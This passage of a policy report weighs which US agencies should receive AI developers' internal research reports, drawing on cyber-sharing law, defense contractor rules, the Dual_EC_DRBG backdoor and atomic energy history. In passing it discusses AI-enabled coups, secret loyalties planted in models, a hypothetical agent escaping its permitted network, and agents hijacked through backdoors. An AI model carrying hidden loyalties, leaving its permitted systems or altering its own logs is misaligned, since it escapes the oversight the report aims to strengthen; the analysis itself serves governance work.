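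Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine that danger in their 2025 report AI-Enabled Coups. They point out that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and they describe three ways AI could change this. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, which could pass it on to later models it helped develop. Or a small group could get sole access to AI much better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

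Secret loyalties are a particular worry with automated research because fewer people look at each change to the next model. A good internal research report could help by listing who can give instructions to the research agents, who can alter a model's training goals, and who checks both. The Institute for Progress's list comes close, with entries on behavior specifications and human review. Such a report would offer some protection against a rogue executive. If it went only to defense officials, it would offer much less protection against those officials, and they would learn from it which company had the model most worth controlling.

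An officer who learned from item (b) that a company had an unreleased model far ahead of its public one couldn't run that model, but the knowledge could help the government take control of it. A defense secretary who knew of such a model could threaten to use the Defense Production Act to get it, as Hegseth did with Claude, and outsiders might never learn what the dispute was about.

Sending reports to Commerce would only partly solve this, because the commerce secretary also answers to the president. If the danger is that a president might abuse AI, someone outside the executive branch has to know what exists. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials. That seems too little, because senators who confirm an official, as they did Clayton in July, don't learn what is in the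 reports he later reads. Giving Congress and at least one civilian office regular access to the reports would do more, since an abuse would stay hidden only if several people kept quiet.

Of the four claims, this one gives the best reason to worry about making the NSA the only recipient, but much less reason to worry about the NSA receiving a copy. If only a company's executives know about a powerful model, telling anyone else spreads that knowledge.

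### Would officials decide worse without the security agencies?

People who want security agencies involved can also reply that automated AI research is already a security matter, whatever the government calls it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, asserts that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee for allegedly hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. Clayton cited the case as a sign of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but he didn't say a foreign government was behind it.

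Aschenbrenner describes a decision that shows why officials might need this information. A company's safety tests give unclear results, and its staff want to delay the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the company's model weights and is racing ahead. A civilian official who knew only about the tests might order the delay without realizing that China may already be building on the same model, while a defense official who knew only about the theft might order the company to hurry even though its own staff didn't trust the model.

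American officials would also have to decide how to respond to the theft. If the model is unsafe, China now has the same problem, and warning China might be better than training the next version faster. That decision would require someone who understood the test results, someone who knew how reliable the intelligence was, and someone who could use the incident channel.

Excluding the security agencies from that decision would clearly make it worse. But an intelligence officer could tell the meeting about the theft without receiving the company's report first, as long as the officials who had the report knew about the meeting and invited her.

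## What do earlier disputes over civilian and military recipients show?

Presidents and Congress have argued since 1945 about whether civilians or the security agencies should hold sensitive technical information. They chose civilian bodies to handle atomic energy, computer security standards and warnings about cyberattacks. Each time, defense agencies kept some access or influence, such as a copy of the information or a formal right to advise. Only defense contractors report to a military recipient; they must tell the Pentagon when hackers get into certain systems. None of these disputes was about a company's account of its own research, so some of their lessons don't apply to AI.

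### Who should hear about cyberattacks?

In 2011, companies that found an intruder in their networks often kept quiet, partly because they feared being sued for telling competitors or officials. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, and Dutch Ruppersberger, its senior Democrat, proposed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA) to protect companies that shared information about intrusions. The bill would have let a company send that information to any federal agency, including the NSA.

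The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* of April 2012 said that President Obama's advisers would recommend a veto. It argued that the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence activity and that a civilian department, Homeland Security, had to have a central role. It also objected that companies wouldn't have to remove personal information, and that the bill would block lawsuits even when a company's actions led to someone's death. The House passed the bill anyway, but the Senate never voted on it.

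Rogers and Ruppersberger tried again in 2013. Under the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (2013), a company could still choose any agency, but that agency had to pass the information to a Homeland Security center as close to real time as possible. The NSA could therefore have received the information first and passed it to a civilian department. The company could stop the transfer if it decided that passing the information on would undermine its purpose in sharing. The bill also barred officials from using the information for regulation, let people harmed by deliberate misuse sue the government, and forbade agencies to require information in return for their own warnings.

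This didn't satisfy the critics. EPIC's *White House Threatens to Veto CISPA Unless Privacy Protections Improved* (2013) warned that companies could give the NSA vast amounts of customer information. FCW's *White House warns of CISPA veto* (2013) reported that Obama's advisers again threatened a veto on April 16 and asked Congress to put civilian agencies on the front lines.

Two days later, the sponsors accepted an amendment naming offices in the Homeland Security and Justice Departments as the recipients. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act* (2013), Doug LaMalfa of California said that Chinese spies were stealing core research from American companies. Officials now say much the same about AI. Dan Maffei of New York said he worried more about the Chinese government reading Americans' private information than about the U.S.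 government doing so. LaMalfa also proposed a clause stating that nothing in the bill authorized the NSA to target Americans for surveillance. Rogers supported it, though he said the bill had never allowed such surveillance.

The House passed this bill too, and the Senate again did not act on it. Seven weeks after the House vote, Edward Snowden's leaks made direct sharing with the NSA much harder to defend.

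Congress settled the question in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the law, companies send "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or a description of malicious software, to a portal at Homeland Security, now run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The president may set up a second portal elsewhere, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. A company can still talk to the NSA directly, but it generally needs to use the civilian portal to get the law's protection from lawsuits.

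But the portal must forward indicators automatically to seven bodies, among them the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the DNI's office. Homeland Security can't hold one back from the Pentagon on its own, because all seven must agree to any control that delays or changes the information. The control must also apply equally to all of them and take effect before any of them uses the information. The law therefore determined which agency companies dealt with but had much less effect on which agencies got the information. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists the NSA among the defense agencies that received indicators through the portal in 2023 and 2024.

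The law limits what all the recipients may do with the indicators. They can use them for cybersecurity, to prevent certain serious harms, and to prosecute listed crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft. They generally can't use them to regulate a company's lawful activities, and they must withhold them from anyone who files a freedom of information request.

### Did companies use the civilian portal?

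They did at first. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by Homeland Security's inspector general on the portal's automated service:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
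| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that CISA partly blamed the earlier collapse on a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant left in 2024.

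The inspector general attributed the loss of participants partly to poor outreach. Worry about the NSA doesn't explain the loss well, because the Defense Department's legal right to automatic copies was the same in 2020, when participation peaked, as in 2024. The figures show that choosing a civilian recipient isn't enough to keep companies reporting voluntarily. They can't show whether the civilian portal attracted companies that would have avoided an NSA portal, because nobody ran one for comparison.

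Justice Department officials told the inspectors general that, despite the legal limits, some companies still expected cooperation with law enforcement to bring them regulatory trouble. Yet senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall using the shared information as evidence in any criminal case, though the department doesn't keep count. An AI company might be just as hard to reassure about reporting an escaped agent, even if Congress wrote good limits and officials kept to them.

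Many of the indicators weren't very useful. The Commerce Department complained that they often lacked enough context to tell whether they were still relevant, and one Treasury office received some from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Treasury also found classified information hard to act on, and when another agency declassified it, the context was often missing. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it had decided that their successes didn't justify the cost.

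That last decision somewhat weakens the argument that the NSA's secret knowledge makes it the best recipient. But CISA was judging a machine that blocks addresses from a classified list, which is quite different from an analyst who warns one company about one spy.

The precedent can be applied to item (d) of the hypothetical report, the attempted login to the server with the training code. A developer could send the address behind the attempt through the portal, and the Defense Department would automatically receive a copy. But in 2024 an average of about 28,000 indicators came in each day, and the portal doesn't tell other agencies who sent an indicator unless the sender consents. NSA analysts could therefore have the address without knowing that it had been used in an attempted login at an AI developer.

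Items (a) and (b), the rise in AI-led research and the unreleased model's lead, aren't threat indicators, so the law doesn't cover them. Congress could copy the law's design for research reports, but forwarding these items automatically would be a mistake. Unlike an attacker's address, which has to reach defenders quickly, a count of AI-led research tasks can wait until an official has decided who needs it.

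Congress has kept renewing the law through short extensions. It expired in the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and again briefly in early 2026. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that the extension Trump signed in February 2026 applied retroactively to the original expiry date. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* found that the autumn lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have depended on the legal protection less than their lobbyists suggested, or they may have expected Congress to restore it.

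The law's latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defense bill that would renew the law through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that the main obstacle to a separate long-term renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who wants it to include a provision on free speech. The delay affects AI directly. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depended on the law's protections.

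For AI, some members of Congress now want nearly the opposite of the 2015 arrangement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the NSA and others, but developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying it.

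This information would concern particular models that a company was preparing to deploy, so it wouldn't be a regular report on automated research, but it would tell the NSA much more about that research than the agency can now require companies to disclose. In 2015 Congress did not allow the NSA to run even a backup channel for receiving lists of suspicious addresses.

### Defense contractors report to the Pentagon

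The 2015 law left one military recipient in place. Since November 2013, the Defense Department has used a contract clause that requires companies to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. The department widened this duty in 2015. The clause covers incidents that affect certain unclassified defense information, the systems that hold it, or work that the contract designates as critical to military operations.

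The contractor has to investigate what the intruder reached, report through a Defense Department website, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3). It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine the copies on request. DC3 analyzes the reports and warns other contractors. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General describes DC3 as the program's operational focal point.

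The department argues that it should receive the reports because, if someone steals the drawings for a missile from a supplier, the people who rely on that missile need to know quickly. Contractors worried about the cost, the short deadline, and government access to equipment that also held other customers' data.

DC3 sends the reports to the department's buyers, the officers who manage the affected contracts. To avoid discouraging honesty, the rules bar buyers from treating a report by itself as evidence that a company's security was inadequate. Outside firms that help the department handle the reports must keep them confidential, and a contractor can sue for damages if one of these firms misuses its information. An AI company that volunteered a report to the NSA would have no such remedy.

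The results are hard to judge from outside. In November 2022 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Defense Department find a way to get more complete and timely reports from contractors, so a legal duty and a fixed deadline hadn't solved the problem. This is only weak evidence that companies hold back because the reader is a customer, since companies also gave incomplete information to Homeland Security, which wasn't buying weapons from them.

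The system has nonetheless operated for over a decade, which is good evidence that companies can accept a mandatory military recipient. But they accepted it as a condition of selling to the military, and the reports are about the military's own information. Suppose the unknown party in item (d) had broken into a system where the developer kept drawings for a Pentagon project. The developer would have 72 hours to report it. If the system held only the developer's training code, this clause wouldn't require a report, even though a foreign government might value the code much more than the drawings.

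Congress could give a civilian reporting system the same deadline, duty to preserve evidence and right to sue, since none of them depends on the reports going to the Pentagon. The main reason the Pentagon receives the reports is that the stolen information belongs to its own projects. That reason mostly doesn't apply to AI companies' internal research.

### Computer standards and the NSA's advice

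In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which put the defense secretary in charge of protecting the government's computer systems, with the NSA's director as "national manager." The directive covered classified information and unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. In October 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued a policy that extended the unclassified category to information about other government interests, including agriculture and industry. Officials from the security agencies had also visited Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, to discuss restricting what foreigners could look up.

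Supporters of the NSA's role argued that it had the country's best experts and that a second program elsewhere would duplicate its work. Opponents in the House thought an agency accustomed to secrecy shouldn't set the rules for ordinary civilian records. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987, and Congress passed the Computer Security Act later that year. The act made the National Bureau of Standards (soon renamed NIST) responsible for writing security standards for most unclassified federal systems. The bureau was to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate.

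Congress had chosen the civilian body, but the NSA still had most of the experts. *Privacy on the Line*, a history by Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, puts the bureau's computer security staff in 1987 at 16 people and the NSA's unclassified program at 300. In 1989 the two agencies signed a memorandum that set up a joint working group, with three members from each, to review proposed standards before the public saw them. The Government Accountability Office (then the General Accounting Office) questioned whether this undermined the responsibilities Congress had given NIST.

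The most serious known failure involved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. NIST published it in 2006 as one of four approved methods. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, which came from the NSA.

At each step the method held a secret number, *s*. It multiplied *Q* by *s* to produce its output and multiplied *P* by *s* to produce its next secret. Ordinarily an outsider who saw the output couldn't work out the next secret. But suppose the person who chose the points knew a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then *sP* = *d*(*sQ*). That person could recover *sQ* from the output, multiply it by *d*, and predict every random number that followed. (The method removed 16 bits from each output, but this left only about 65,000 possibilities to try.)

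Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in August 2007, but didn't claim that anyone knew *d*. NIST kept recommending the method for six more years, until newspapers published reports based on Snowden's documents. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed method. The NSA has never publicly confirmed that it knew *d*, so the evidence that the agency influenced the standard is stronger than the evidence of exactly what it could do with the method.

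The weakness could also help other intruders. In December 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different point, which would have let the intruder read traffic that was meant to be private.

An outside panel that reviewed NIST's work in 2014 included Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of a widely used encryption method, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. The panel concluded that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers.

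This case involves almost the same pair of agencies as the current dispute, since CAISI is part of NIST. If Commerce received the reports, CAISI would probably ask the NSA about item (c), the escaped agent. If the agent had exploited a flaw that the NSA's hackers were also using abroad, the NSA could mislead CAISI without lying, by advising that the flaw was minor and that other matters were more urgent. CAISI would need its own experts to see that the advice was bad.

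CAISI would also get less help from outsiders. Shumow and Ferguson could examine Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published it, and they described the problem 14 months later. Outsiders like them could not examine a confidential research report. It would therefore be even more important for CAISI than it was for NIST to have independent experts, and to keep a record of the NSA's advice that a cleared auditor could read later.

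### Civilian control of atomic energy

In October 1945 Congress began considering the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department supported. The bill would have put atomic energy under a part-time commission and allowed military officers to hold senior posts. Supporters wanted to keep the wartime project running and its secrets safe. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against the bill in Washington, objecting that military control and harsh secrecy rules would hold back research. Senator Brien McMahon proposed full-time civilian commissioners instead.

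News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946 while senators were working on McMahon's bill. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the wartime project. The senators kept the civilian commission but made the secrecy rules much stricter. They changed the title of the section on information from "dissemination" to "control".

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946, created a commission of five civilians who needed Senate confirmation. The commission had to keep a Military Liaison Committee informed of work with military uses, and if that committee objected to a decision, the secretaries of war and the navy could take the matter to the president. The act also set up a joint committee of Congress, with nine members from each chamber, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed." Congress later used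 the same phrase in the reporting requirements for its intelligence committees.

At the same time, the act required secrecy for all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission released it. The rule applied as soon as anyone produced the data, including people outside the government. Anyone who disclosed the data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

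The civilian commission used secrecy to protect itself as well as the country. In April 1947 one of its officials, an Army colonel, wrote that documents about experiments on humans should be classified as secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. In some of those experiments, researchers had injected hospital patients with plutonium. The government didn't give a full public account of them until the 1990s.

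Military control of the bombs also grew. Truman at first kept them in the commission's custody, but in 1951 he transferred some complete weapons to the Air Force, and by the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the stockpile. A civilian recipient of AI research reports could lose influence in a similar way, particularly in a crisis. The parallel is loose, however, because the bombs were always meant for military use, and most of AI companies' research is not.

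A much larger difference is who did the work. The commission owned the laboratories, factories and nuclear material, so it was running a program itself and didn't depend on reports from private companies. AI companies own their models and publish some of their results. Under a secrecy rule like the one from 1946, OpenAI would have needed the government's permission to publish its own count of agent-workdays.

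Despite that difference, the act and CAISI's recent silence both show that Congress can't secure openness just by choosing a civilian recipient. Congress could also set up a committee like the joint committee, whose members had a legal right to know about the commission's secret work. But that right didn't make them tough overseers, and the joint committee became one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, partly because it had been both promoting the industry and regulating its safety.

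Strict secrecy also damaged relations with an ally. British scientists had helped build the first bombs under wartime agreements that most members of Congress knew nothing about, and the act cut Britain off from the information it expected to receive. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, and Congress didn't restore most of the cooperation until 1958. If Congress wrote secrecy rules for AI research reports today, it would need to decide in advance what officials could share with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests some of the same companies' models.

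## Could the work be divided between civilian and intelligence agencies?

Congress could give the NSA the attempted login in item (d) without giving it the rest of the hypothetical report. Whether that would work depends on who reads the report first and who decides what to pass on. Four designs cover most of the possibilities:

- **NSA only.** The company reports to the NSA, or to another Defense Department office, and to nobody else.
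- **Dual filing.** The company sends the same report to the NSA and the Commerce Department at the same time.
- **Commerce first.** The company reports to Commerce, which must pass certain items to the NSA under conditions fixed in advance.
- **Joint office.** The company reports to one office where civilian and intelligence staff work together.

No government appears to have tried any of these arrangements for full reports on automated research, so the comparison relies on how agencies handle similar information. It also assumes that Congress has made the reports mandatory, since a company with a choice could report to the most lenient recipient or not report at all.

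### NSA only

If only the NSA received the report, its analysts could check the address behind item (d) against foreign intelligence the day it arrived, without waiting for a civilian office to forward it. But Commerce could question how the company had counted the AI-led research tasks in item (a) only if the NSA passed the figure on, which it would have little reason to do. Other developers would learn from item (c), the agent that left its permitted network, only if the NSA decided to warn them. If an NSA analyst overlooked that item, no other official could catch the mistake, because none would have a copy of the report.

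A Defense Department office outside the NSA would probably be a worse choice. It would still have to forward item (d) to someone with access to foreign intelligence, and it would be closer to the officials who negotiate prices with AI companies. Those officials would be very interested in item (b), the unreleased model's lead over the public one.

### Dual filing

The October guide already recommends voluntary dual filing for control incidents and near-misses. One office may catch what the other misses. If each office overlooks one important item in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook only one in 25. But each office might also read less carefully because the other has a copy. If each began to overlook half of the important items, still independently, both would miss one in four, which is worse than the one in five that a single careful office would miss.

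Two offices can also give a company conflicting instructions. Suppose the NSA suspects that a foreign service is behind item (d) and wants the company to leave the stolen account working for a week so it can watch the intruder. CAISI suspects the escaped agent and wants the company to shut down the server that night. To prevent such conflicts, a law requiring dual filing would need to put one office in charge of each kind of item.

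China has divided this work further, and the results aren't encouraging. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes oversight there as scattered among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others. Some of these agencies lack technical skill, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

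Dual filing would also give the NSA items (a) and (b), which it doesn't need to catch a spy, and would create a second place where a thief could steal them.

### Commerce first

Commerce would read all four items. It would keep item (a) and question the company about it. From item (b), it might give the NSA only the project's internal name and the location of the model weights, because an analyst would need those to recognize a threat to the project. It would tell CISA what the agent in item (c) had touched. It would forward item (d) to the NSA within hours, along with the agent's logs for the same period.

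This resembles the Institute for Progress's division of labor, with a firm rule about when Commerce must call the NSA. Egan and colleagues also favor CAISI as the lead agency. They recommend that the White House's science office plan for compulsory information sharing in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate. One possible basis is the subpoena power in the Defense Production Act. The government conducted 17 industry studies under the same section of the act between 2018 and 2024.

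The main problem is Commerce's own weakness. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or five or six allowing for vacations and sick leave. That is a lot of staff for CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Delo puts it at $15 million. Egan and colleagues recommended $59.2 million a year. They also found that the best-paid job in the budget covering CAISI's AI evaluations paid about $164,000, when OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity for a job on its own evaluation team. CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

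CISA, which has long run a round-the-clock operations center, could take the urgent calls. Or companies could report a suspected break-in directly to the FBI or NSA and send Commerce a copy. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated government body. With that distinction, companies could exchange suspicious addresses with the NSA every day while Commerce remained the designated body for reports.

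### Joint office

In a joint office, a CAISI researcher reading about the escaped agent could ask the NSA officer at the next desk about the login attempt. A joint office would connect items (c) and (d) faster than any other design. Commerce's AI Safety Institute set a partial precedent in November 2024, when it set up and chaired a task force on AI and national security whose members included the NSA and the Energy Department. But the task force was meant to test models, and companies didn't send it regular reports about their research.

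The same closeness makes it hard to keep information from anyone in the office. The joint unit on Chinese technology that Fist and colleagues propose would have common leadership, access permissions and computer systems. Those features would help analysts hunting for a Chinese spy, but in an office that held American companies' secrets, they would let an officer who needed only item (d) also read item (b).

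The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force alongside intelligence and defense officials. Within days of the White House accord, the FTC took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report. A company that described item (c) to the whole force would therefore be informing the head of an agency that might sue it. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's new task force is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and also organizes the department's civil and criminal AI cases.

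The law would also have to place a joint office within a particular agency. If that agency were the NSA, its secrecy statute would cover the office's work. In a more modest version, the NSA and FBI would lend a few officers to Commerce, where they could read the reports but take back only the items that Commerce was allowed to forward. The law would have to require these officers to follow Commerce's rules while they worked there.

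The table compares the four designs if each works roughly as intended.

| Design | Who learns what | How fast | Who may act | What Congress and the public see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA only | The NSA sees everything and others see what it passes on | Same day for (d), while (a) to (c) may wait | The NSA warns companies and the FBI investigates | The intelligence and armed services committees can ask, and the public may see nothing |
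| Dual filing | The NSA and Commerce both see everything | Same day at both | Both, with a risk of conflicting instructions | Both sets of committees can ask, and the public can request Commerce's copy |
| Commerce first | Commerce sees everything, and the NSA sees (d) and small parts of (b) and (c) | Hours for (d) if Commerce recognizes it, weeks if it doesn't | Commerce questions the company on (a) to (c), while the NSA and FBI pursue (d) | The Commerce committees can ask about the report, the intelligence committees about (d), and the public can request Commerce's copy |
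| Joint office | Everyone in the office can see everything unless it builds internal barriers | Minutes or hours | Whichever agency its charter puts in charge | Depends mostly on which department it belongs to |

For these four items, sending the reports to Commerce first gives each agency roughly what it can use. But having too few people at Commerce to read the reports would hurt this design more than the others.

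### What Britain has and hasn't published

Britain already has a civilian body with close ties to intelligence agencies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, treated a better understanding of advanced AI's capabilities and risks as the first step toward regulating it. The institute isn't a regulator, and companies give it access to their models voluntarily.

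In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and publicized its links to the security agencies. The institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the announcement in Startups Magazine. The center is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community," Computer Weekly reported. AISI describes its interim director, Adam Beaumont, as GCHQ's former chief AI officer, and its advisory board includes national security figures.

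The public therefore knows who the institute's partners are and where some of its leaders came from. But no published document appears to specify which company information AISI may give to GCHQ, whether GCHQ may use it in its own hacking, or when either must delete it. This leaves critics with little evidence. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) took AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military uses of AI. The partnership doesn't show that defense scientists read companies' confidential results, but outsiders can't rule it out.

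If a developer gave AISI the hypothetical report, item (d) would presumably go to the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organizations deal with serious attacks. Item (b) might go with it. A reporter could ask the department for its records, but British freedom of information law exempts anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to GCHQ, and GCHQ itself doesn't have to answer requests.

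Agencies can also share information with other countries. Under a May 2026 agreement, described in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, AISI and its Australian counterpart will share information on frontier AI capabilities. A developer would want to know whether the shared information could include its own results.

Yet AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, is currently more open than CAISI. It publishes a report on trends in frontier AI and, according to Fist and colleagues, disclosed an incident from its own cyber testing. So a civilian institute led by a former intelligence official can still publish. There is much less evidence about whether Britain's agencies respect companies' secrets, because neither the rules nor any breaches of them appear to be public.

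### When should Commerce call the NSA?

A trigger is a condition that obliges Commerce to forward an item. It guards against an official who leaves a break-in in a pile, and also against one who forwards everything so that nobody can blame him later. A short list might be enough:

- An unidentified party tries to reach model weights or training code, and within 24 hours the company can't trace the attempt to its own staff or agents.
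- The company or Commerce finds evidence that a foreign government directed an incident.
- A company's agent enters a government computer system or one in another country.

Item (d) meets the first condition and items (a) and (b) meet none. Item (c) would meet the third only if the agent had reached such a system.

The conditions shouldn't depend on how much damage an incident did, because an attempted login does no damage but may be the only sign of a spy. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

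Copying the October guide's definition of a control incident would cause a different problem, because the definition leaves out agents that an attacker has manipulated. National Law Review notes that this exclusion covers manipulation through a backdoor planted in the model. The NSA would want to know about an agent hijacked by a foreign service more than about almost any other event.

The deadline for reporting an incident should run from when someone at the company first has good reason to suspect it. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, according to TechRadar, and a deadline that started only at confirmation would have allowed that whole delay.

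A company could evade the triggers with bland wording, such as "authentication anomalies" for item (d). Yes-or-no questions on the form would make this harder, because a knowingly false "no" could be a crime. Officials could evade the triggers by adding a final condition for "other matters of national security," which could cover nearly every report. To prevent that, Congress would need to make the list exhaustive and require a public rule for any addition.

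An outside assessor could check whether Commerce applied the list properly. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would use federally funded research centers to assess models. It is modeled on a program for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine the product and the government decides. A center could similarly review a sample of research reports each quarter and tell Commerce which items it should have forwarded. The paper concedes that an extra assessor adds time and expense, so the review should come after urgent items have gone to the NSA. The centers the paper names have close ties to the defense agencies, but Egan and colleagues point out that Commerce already has a partnership with MITRE to run a cybersecurity center. Commerce could use that arrangement instead.

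### What may the recipients do with the information?

A use limit could restrict prosecutors as well as stop the NSA's hackers and the Pentagon's buyers from exploiting the reports. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what failed, and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

The easiest way around such a limit is to claim that the information came from somewhere else. An NSA hacker who had read about a software flaw in item (c) might even believe that he had found it himself. Criminal law has a rule for a similar problem. When the government forces a witness to testify in exchange for immunity, prosecutors who later charge that witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source, as the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). Congress could likewise bar an agency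 from using a flaw unless the agency produces a dated record showing that it knew about the flaw before the company's report arrived.

Companies could also abuse the limits. A developer that had broken the law might put the facts in a report and then claim that nobody could use them. The law should therefore restrict only the use of the report itself, so that prosecutors can still prove the same facts from other evidence.

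On November 12, officials on the Super Intelligence Force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension, Shorouk News reported. They feared that existing enforcement policies discouraged companies from sharing important information. A month earlier, the force had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that failed to report. Egan and colleagues had suggested liability protection as a possible incentive, but a recommendation to agencies gives companies much less certainty than a statute and wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

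### How would anyone know who had read a report?

An access log could show that a procurement officer had opened item (b), but it can't record a conversation between officials, and it works badly if officials use AI to read the reports. If an AI search system had indexed the reports, an analyst could ask which developer was furthest ahead and get an answer based on item (b), while the log would show only that the search system had opened the file. A useful log would have to record the analyst's name and question too.

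Someone other than the NSA should keep the log of what NSA officers read in Commerce's files. The TechRadar article advises companies to store records of AI agents' behavior where the agents can't alter them, and to check an agent's account of itself. This is good advice for agencies too, and Commerce's inspector general could hold the log.

Deletion dates limit how much a thief or a future official could find. The NSA's normal five-year limit is far too long for item (b), which Commerce could delete when the company releases the model or after a year, whichever comes first. An agency could evade the date by copying the contents into a memo or by training an AI system on the report. Any such memo would therefore have to carry the same deletion date as its source. Training is much harder to undo, so Congress should forbid agencies from training AI systems on the reports.

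Deletion can also protect officials from blame. If Commerce ignored item (c) and the agent later caused serious harm, investigators would need the original report. Commerce could quickly delete sensitive details such as server addresses, but leave a sealed copy of each incident report with its inspector general for longer.

### What should Congress and the public receive?

An unclassified summary lets outsiders see whether the arrangement works. According to The Vanguard USA, the October guide's final practice is for companies to share incident details with the public where appropriate, as early as feasible. A government summary could add figures that no single company has, such as how many developers reported late, how many items Commerce forwarded to the NSA, and how long it typically took to forward them.

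The law should list the figures that officials must publish, because they could satisfy a loosely worded requirement with general statements about their commitment to innovation. But if a summary showed that Commerce had forwarded a single suspected foreign intrusion in March, the intruder might realize that the company had noticed. Publishing the figures every six months, after a delay, would reduce that risk.

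The full reports to Congress should go to at least the commerce and intelligence committees, because a single committee can become too friendly with the agency it oversees, as happened with atomic energy. Egan and colleagues propose a White House-led working group that would report regularly to Congress. This would help legislators, but the White House would be describing its own performance, so Commerce's inspector general could send a separate account.

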